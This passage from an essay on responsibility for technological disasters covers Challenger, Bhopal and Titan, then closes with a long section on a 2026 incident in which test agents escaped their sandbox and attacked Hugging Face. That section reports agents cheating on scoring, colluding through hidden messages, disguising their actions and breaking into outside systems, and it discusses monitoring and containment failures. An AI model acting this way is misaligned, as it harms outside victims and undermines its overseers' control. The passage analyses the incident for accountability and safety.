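During a conference call that evening, NASA managers challenged Thiokol's advice. George Hardy, one of NASA's senior engineering managers, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the objections of two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson.

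Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor would fail. No engineer could prove that, because rings had sealed before despite the damage. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the dispute. The launch director later said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known.

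### How damage became normal

*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, summarizes the commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people concluded, less carefully, that the managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than deliberately breaking rules. When they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, decided it was acceptable and recorded their reasons. They then judged the next flight against the new standard, so similar damage no longer seemed unusual. She called this the normalization of deviance.

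Much of the commission's evidence supports her. NASA managers signed a waiver when they stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, and Thiokol received copies. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and NASA briefed headquarters in detail about the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Even Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, meaning within the temperature range of earlier flights.

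But the managers did not follow every rule. NASA required them to report launch restrictions to the next level of management, but they did not. They also did not log the burned rings as anomalies, so the damage never entered a system designed to alert senior managers.

If Vaughan is right, most of those involved did not think they were doing anything wrong. Rosen and Zimmerman trace blame back to knowing wrongdoing, so their view could excuse nearly everyone. Sher's view is more plausible here, because the managers had years to ask why a ring that was never supposed to burn kept burning. Even if they had come to regard the burning as normal, the engineers' objection that evening gave them a specific reason to stop, and a day's delay would have been a small loss compared with seven lives.

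Vaughan's account is still important for preventing accidents, because dismissing a few reckless managers would not help much if careful people could drift into the same decision. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

### Bhopal

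On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticides, at a factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. The mixture heated up, and a cloud of gas drifted over people asleep in their homes. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India, in which the American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares.

People inside the company knew the Bhopal plant was dangerous. Multinational Monitor reported in 1985 that the plant had four serious accidents between December 1981 and October 1982, one of which killed a worker. Inspectors from the American parent company visited in 1982 and warned that toxic material could escape. By the night of the disaster, managers had turned off the refrigeration that was supposed to keep the liquid methyl isocyanate cold and slow any reaction. Countercurrents, in an account sympathetic to the survivors,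 says this saved $37.68 a day.

Critics also blame the design. According to an opinion article in The Hindu, a project costing $28 million would have reduced the parent company's stake to below half, so the parent cut the budget to $20 million. The article quotes a 1973 planning document in which the company acknowledged a higher risk of "poor performance" than if it had used proven technology throughout. This is good evidence that the company accepted a commercial risk to keep control, but "poor performance" can simply mean lower output, so the document does not show that anyone foresaw a gas leak. The case against turning off the refrigeration is much stronger, because everyone knew its purpose.

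Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled employee deliberately put water into the tank. Many investigators and campaigners reject this. But even if it is true, it does not excuse the state of the safety equipment, which should have limited the damage whether the water came from sabotage, a leaking valve or a careless cleaner.

The death toll from the Bhopal gas leak is disputed. The 1989 settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths. The official compensation system later recognized more than 5,000, and some campaigners estimate over 20,000, including people who died years later. The toll is hard to establish because many victims had no medical records, and because it is hard to tell how many later deaths were due to the gas and how many to poverty, other illnesses or polluted water.

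The Indian government had passed a law in 1985 giving itself the sole right to represent the victims. It sued Union Carbide for about $3.3 billion, then settled for $470 million without asking them. State-controlled institutions owned shares in the Indian company, so the government was not an impartial representative. About 570,000 claims eventually succeeded. Leaving aside interest, an equal division would have given each claimant

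$470 million / 570,000 ≈ $825.

In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused the government's request to make the company pay more, partly because so much time had passed.

The criminal case took even longer. The Supreme Court reduced the charges in 1996, which limited the possible sentence to two years. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former managers of causing death by negligence, sentenced them to the full two years and released them on bail. According to the DNA India opinion column *Did UCC mislead India while seeking licence?*, the judge rejected the argument that the Indian company's chairman, Keshub Mahindra, had been unaware of what was going on. Warren Anderson, the head of the American parent company, had flown to Bhopal after the leak, where police arrested him and released him on bail. He left India, never returned for trial and died in 2014.

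Muralidhar (2004), a lawyer who studied the litigation, concluded that Bhopal symbolized the failure of the legal system. The 2010 verdict did little to change that. By then some of the defendants were in their seventies or eighties, and many of the people they had harmed were dead.

The factory also left toxic waste in the soil and groundwater. Residents sued the parent company in New York, arguing that it had helped design the plant and its waste disposal system. A federal judge ruled against them in *Jagarnath Sahu v. Union Carbide Corporation* (US District Court Southern District of New York, 2014). He thought the evidence showed that the parent had played at most a minimal role in the relevant decisions, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The Indian company had returned the land to the state government in 1998. In 2025 contractors burned about 337 tonnes of waste stored at the site,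 but contaminated soil remains.

The New York ruling depended on who had made particular decisions about waste, and it did not settle whether the parent was morally responsible for the gas leak. A parent company that insists on majority control and sends its own safety inspectors cannot fairly deny all responsibility when something goes wrong at the subsidiary. It can leave daily operations to local managers, but it should then make sure they have the money and competent staff to run the plant safely.

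### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took people to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres below the surface. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, usually piloted the submersible *Titan* himself. On 18 June 2023 its hull collapsed on the way down, killing Rush and four passengers.

Most passenger submersibles have hulls of metal or thick acrylic, and independent organizations check their designs. *Titan*'s hull was mainly carbon fibre, which is strong for its weight but had little record of carrying people safely on repeated deep dives. OceanGate argued in 2019 that outside certification would slow innovation. The company described *Titan* as experimental and its paying passengers as "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for small passenger vessels, according to the Salina Post (2025). Former passengers told investigators they had gone for the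 ride, not for scientific research.

*NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (6abc) describes an operations technician who resigned after objecting to this label. He said Rush had told him he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

OceanGate's passengers signed waivers that warned of injury and death. The waivers came much closer to consent than anything the people of Bhopal had, but they were still inadequate. Coast Guard investigators found that passengers did not know the full extent of the experimental engineering or the earlier warnings about it, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. Someone can knowingly accept the dangers of deep water without accepting those of a hull whose builder has ignored its sensor readings. A waiver may protect a company from a lawsuit,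 but it is still wrong for the company to hide the most important facts from the people who sign it.

OceanGate relied on those sensors to warn of damage. The sensors recorded sounds from the carbon fibre and measured how much the hull deformed. After a dive in July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang near the surface, and the readings changed on later dives. OceanGate kept diving in *Titan* that summer, then left it outdoors for the winter and did no preventive maintenance before the next season.

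The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) concluded that OceanGate had misinterpreted its data. The company had also never worked out how many dives the hull could survive, according to The Maritime Executive. A successful dive showed that the hull had been strong enough that day, but it may also have left the hull weaker for the next dive, much as each flight weakened the Comet's fuselage.

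Coast Guard investigators called the deaths aboard the Titan submersible preventable. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes. It also cites a toxic workplace, weak regulation and an ineffective process for protecting whistleblowers. OceanGate, which operated the Titan, had dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he reported safety problems. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew his complaint later that year.

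Rush ignored repeated warnings, as Deliso (2025) reports in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, but others could have stopped him. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the company's structure and internal balance of power had hindered its risk management. A truly independent board could have required certification, and regulators could have refused to classify people who paid up to $250,000 for a trip as research crew.

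### Patterns and exceptions

Investigators do not always blame whoever was nearest the controls. They did at Chernobyl, but after *Challenger* the commission blamed managers and the design of the joint. At Bhopal, it was Union Carbide that tried to blame an unnamed worker. After *Titan*, it was easy to blame Rush because he was both pilot and chief executive.

A more reliable rule is to ask who controls the evidence. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials could withhold the flaw in the control rods and blame the accident entirely on the operators. The *Challenger* commission questioned NASA and Thiokol staff in public, and engineers such as Boisjoly and Allan McDonald contradicted their own managers. Thiokol then demoted McDonald and reinstated him only after pressure from Congress. He later led the redesign of the boosters.

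A stronger pattern is that people treated survival as evidence of safety, as clearly happened with *Challenger* and *Titan*. Before Chernobyl, Soviet engineers made at most very limited changes after a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, and they corrected nothing after discovering the problem with the rods in 1983. The IAEA's advisers found that many people thought the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never arise. At Bhopal, however, the earlier accidents had killed someone, so managers could not honestly have regarded them as successes.

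Surviving earlier trials is some evidence that a technology is safe, which is one reason aircraft make test flights before carrying passengers. But it is poor evidence when the next trial takes place in different conditions, as with the cold launch, or when each trial causes damage that accumulates. Managers should therefore write down what they expect before each trial. If a seal that should stay untouched comes back burned, they should conclude that their prediction was wrong, even if everyone returns safely.

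The people who suffer are also often not the ones who benefit from what is learned, as with the Marshall Islanders after Castle Bravo. Soviet engineers modified other reactors of the Chernobyl type, and shuttle crews after Challenger flew with better seals. After Bhopal, the US Congress required companies to tell American communities about dangerous chemicals nearby. The people of Bhopal had needed that information before the leak, and some of them still live beside contaminated ground.

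*Titan* is a partial exception, because Rush, who made the decisions, shared the danger. He had every selfish reason to make the submersible safe, and he probably sincerely believed it was. Making developers bear the risk themselves can deter those who would knowingly endanger others, but it does little to correct overconfidence.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators, misled by confusing instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Containment protected most people nearby from serious harm. A presidential commission acknowledged the operators' errors but put much of the responsibility on poor training, the control room's design, the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator. After the accident, the industry changed its training and control rooms and began to share information about failures. In 1984 prosecutors won a conviction against the company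 that ran the plant for falsifying leak tests before the accident, but the fine was only $45,000.

Even at Three Mile Island, people had failed to learn from an earlier near miss. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the customers did not receive a clear warning. Three Mile Island shows that blaming operators and harming neighbours are avoidable, but it also supports the worry that people may not learn from near misses.

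These cases cannot show how often such warnings turn out to be right. After a disaster, investigators search the files for every memo that predicted it. Few people search the files of plants that ignored a warning and never had an accident, or that spent a fortune on a danger that did not exist. People can therefore easily overestimate how obvious the danger was. This is a reason to judge managers by how seriously they looked into a warning, which investigators can establish from records made at the time.

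### Punishing people and learning from them

Punishment can interfere with learning, because people who expect to go to prison for telling the truth have a good reason to withhold it. Multinational Monitor complained in 1985 that the full story of the Bhopal gas leak was still unknown. Indian police investigators had seized the plant's documents immediately after the leak, which protected the evidence for a trial but also kept it from people who wanted to prevent another leak.

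Aviation has dealt with this conflict for longer than most industries. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. This was one reason the American government introduced the confidential reporting system that NASA runs.

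Denmark provides more direct evidence that fear discourages reporting. Before 2001, air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes they reported. Parliament then passed a law that protected people from punishment if they reported mistakes promptly, and that kept their names confidential. In the first year, controllers filed more than 900 reports, compared with about 15 the year before. Many of these reports may have been trivial, so the increase does not prove that flying became safer, but airlines can correct only the mistakes they know about.

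Confidentiality should cover the identity of the person who reports a danger, but the danger should be disclosed. Soviet authorities kept the details of the 1975 accident near Leningrad secret, so the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there. This secrecy protected the reactor's designers and left the operators in danger.

International aviation rules also state that accident investigations exist only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law bars people from using NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses can therefore discuss their mistakes with investigators a little more freely. Prosecutors and victims can still gather their own evidence, but they may have to re-establish facts that investigators have already found.

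The *Titan* case shows why both kinds of inquiry can be useful. The NTSB looked for the causes and recommended changes. The Coast Guard's board did the same, and also said it would have referred Rush's case to the Justice Department had he survived. But when the same investigators can recommend both a new safety rule and a prosecution, an employee may reasonably wonder which his answers will be used for. It is safer to have different people do the two jobs, and to tell every witness which job the interviewer is doing.

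### Does this protect executives?

The most serious objection to this approach is that it may protect powerful people who never needed protection. A pilot who admits a mistake gives others something to learn from, but an executive who cancels a safety test to save money may use the approach's language about systems and learning to avoid answering for a deliberate choice.

Aviation has the best system of any industry for learning from accidents, yet no executive stood trial over the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators found that a flight control system relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. American prosecutors charged one former Boeing employee, a senior pilot who had dealt with the regulator over training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing reached a $2.5 billion settlement with the government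 in 2021, and in 2025 a judge reluctantly dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request.

But the reporting system did not cause this outcome, since its protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Prosecutors mainly struggled, as they usually do, to prove what an individual knew in an organization where thousands of people had contributed. Abolishing protection for pilots and mechanics would not have made that easier, and might have deprived prosecutors of reports showing what executives had heard.

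Victims also need somebody to answer for what happened. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The Swiss air traffic controller was working alone, and maintenance had left him without some of his equipment. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller at the controller's home. The man had sought an apology from the air traffic control company. Nothing justified the killing, but the company could have apologized much earlier, without waiting for a finding of criminal guilt. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide over how they had allowed the control centre to run at night.

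That verdict is a good model in one respect, since the managers had more control over staffing than the controller did. A fair policy would protect people who report their own mistakes, but not those who conceal or ignore a danger or punish a colleague for reporting it. It would have protected Boisjoly and Lochridge. It would also have required the designers who left the dangerous rods in place to explain themselves, even if the operators at Chernobyl had also made serious mistakes.

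Executives could respond by keeping bad news from reaching them. Regulators can make this harder by requiring someone with the power to stop the work to read the objections and sign a response to them. The night before the *Challenger* launch, NASA asked Thiokol for a signed recommendation. The director of the NASA centre that managed the boosters read it the next morning and was reassured, but he did not pass the earlier objections on to the officials in charge of the launch. If NASA had required those officials to read and answer the Thiokol engineers' objections, they could not have said afterwards that nobody had told them.

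## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI systems could find and exploit security flaws. The systems got out of the test environment and broke into another company's computers. As at Castle Bravo, the test harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part, but this time nobody died and the damage was limited.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on an isolated environment, called a sandbox, to keep them off the internet. Much of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

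Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat. Although they were supposed to work separately, they found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 its models had never solved.

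Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority apparently never joined in.

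OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. The scoring did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and some agents refused to take part.

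Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data to a public page. Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its network. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

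### Warnings before July

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to the same hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
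| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of an internal server that the agents used | Staff took the server offline, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and restarting the tests so soon is the decision that most needs defending. Staff had just found that intruders had taken over a server that helped to confine the agents, and had already linked the hacking test to misuse of that server. They repaired the faults they found, but agents selected for skill at finding faults were likely to find others. The people who approved the restart may not have known what colleagues saw in May. As at the solvent plant, people in the company had the information, but apparently nobody had the job of putting it together.

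Trial and error also works differently for AI agents than for most machines, because agents can learn from their own escapes, so each undetected failure may make the next one more likely. A crack in one Comet did not make cracks in the next Comet harder to detect. But OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the research model more likely to cheat in July. The agents that rebuilt the message system had also been trained while an earlier version of it existed.

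OpenAI already had a system that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it did not run the system on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because staff used what they learned from the attack to improve the system. Even so, leaving the monitor off a test of hacking ability is hard to justify when other safeguards were off too.

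### An investigation on the developer's terms

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned remedies, so the report is good evidence about the agents but provides little about the managers.

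The investigators also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. The *Challenger* commission, by contrast, could question NASA's managers in public and did not depend on future invitations.

The agents could also tamper with the evidence. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

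### Similar incidents

Developers other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, including Google and Meta. It wants developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst.

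California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If so, the agents had reached sensitive outside systems before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### What OpenAI accepted and changed

OpenAI wrote that the attack "should never have occurred" and that the company's poor response to early warnings had contributed to it. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI did not apologize, but it admitted much more than Soviet officials did four months after Chernobyl.

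By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped training and using the research model. It has since disconnected more of its test environments from the internet and begun monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers had expected before the *Challenger* launch.

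OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. When it published its August post, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after the public learned that its agents had also targeted US government websites. The company said it would not resume training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The second pause casts doubt on the first repairs, though some of the website incidents may have happened before OpenAI made them.

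### The legal response

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, and its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but others went to court.

| Date in 2026 | Who is suing whom | Main claim | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida, in a case against OpenAI that began in June | OpenAI misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT | No new models without outside oversight |
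| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, against OpenAI | OpenAI broke California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws | An order against unauthorized access to other people's computers |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Developing AI that the companies cannot control is an unlawful business practice | A ban on systems more capable than each company's best current model |
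| 16 November | California against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Safer testing, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation |

All these claims are allegations. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and neither of the November suits had produced a ruling when the press first covered them. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

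California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the attack, though it does not claim that it was hacked itself (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverting staff time can meet the loss requirement. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

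The four nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own predictions of disaster. They list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The ban they want would cover both development and deployment, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). That ban is much broader than anything the attack alone could justify. A judge might reasonably order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and still be unwilling to decide how capable every company's next model may be.

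A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a large number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This theory suits harms that are hard to compensate for, because the state can ask a court to remove a danger without waiting for each victim to sue. In 2017 a California appeals court used the theory to hold three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, since they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint was already in many thousands of homes, and OpenAI could answer that a contained break-in at one company is not an injury to the community.

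California replies that the attack was not isolated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, and the count might include cases where an agent disobeyed an instruction inside its sandbox. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

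OpenAI's main public defence is that California has singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. That supports applying the same rules to every developer, but it does little to excuse the attack, which was easier to foresee if more companies had already seen agents escape. Courts have also long refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

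### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

The rule prevents a developer from using a responsibility gap as a defense, but it does not make the developer strictly liable. OpenAI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agents acted by themselves. It can still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and the plaintiff must still prove whatever the underlying law requires. Because the rule refers to harm to the plaintiff, LASST may also have to show that an agent's break-in at Hugging Face harmed LASST.

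The computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. It isn't clear whose knowledge would count when an AI agent gains the access.

In their written reasoning, some of the agents described the attack as unauthorized. If an employee had written the same words while breaking into Hugging Face for her employer, a court might attribute her knowledge to the employer. But an AI agent is not legally an employee or a person, and philosophers disagree about whether such a system knows anything. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether the agent knew it lacked authorization, because a person can knowingly enter a building without permission and damage nothing.

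LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. American courts usually find wilful blindness only when someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. On OpenAI's account, staff knew agents had previously reached the internet but did not know the agents were attacking Hugging Face. The missed warnings look more like negligence, or perhaps recklessness in restarting the tests, than a deliberate effort to avoid finding out. Internal messages could change that assessment, and the lawsuits may be the only way for outsiders to see them.

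A computer-crime law written for human hackers may not cover a company that carelessly lets its software hack someone. If so, the company's conduct would still be unacceptable, and lawmakers would need to create an offence based on inadequate containment, like those for companies that let poisonous chemicals escape.

### A contained accident

Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers. The irreversible harms were small. For example, agents copied private data to a public page, and nobody can be sure who saw it. We can therefore learn little directly about catastrophic harm from the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to cause a disaster.

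The incident shows how slowly OpenAI noticed the problem. Twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI's first steps to contain them. If an agent had done something irreversible on the first day, the correction would have come too late. The victim detected the attack, so the limited damage can't be credited to OpenAI's precautions. Many agents also stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

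California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their forecast concerns more capable systems, and one break-in cannot confirm it. But a company has less excuse for treating an escape as a routine fault when its own staff take that risk seriously.

### Was the test itself wrong?

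OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", evidence of what highly capable agents can do without proper safeguards. On this view, the right response is to learn from it and share the lessons. California says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that testing such models in a flawed environment without proper oversight was wrong.

People can learn a great deal from an accident they should have prevented. OpenAI has a reasonable case for testing its models' hacking ability, because if it released a model untested, customers might discover the danger first, with less protection. But this justifies only as much risk to outsiders as the test needs. After 20 July, OpenAI quickly cut off all outbound connections from its research environment, at least for a time. It clearly could have done so earlier, though this would have slowed its research. Hugging Face bore part of the risk so that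 OpenAI could work faster, and it had no say in this.

The phrase "warning shot" also fits the events of May and June better than those of July. The earlier escapes seem to have done little damage outside OpenAI, and they showed that agents could get out of the sandbox. By the time agents attacked Hugging Face in July, somebody at OpenAI had already seen the danger.

Holding OpenAI to account for this may lead other developers to look less closely for incidents or write less down, because much of the case against OpenAI comes from its own report and its own count of incidents. A reporting rule like aviation's could protect an engineer who reports an escape in May, while leaving the company liable if it keeps running the test. The law would also have to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more severely than the escape itself. Otherwise, the companies that looked hardest for problems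 would be the easiest to sue.
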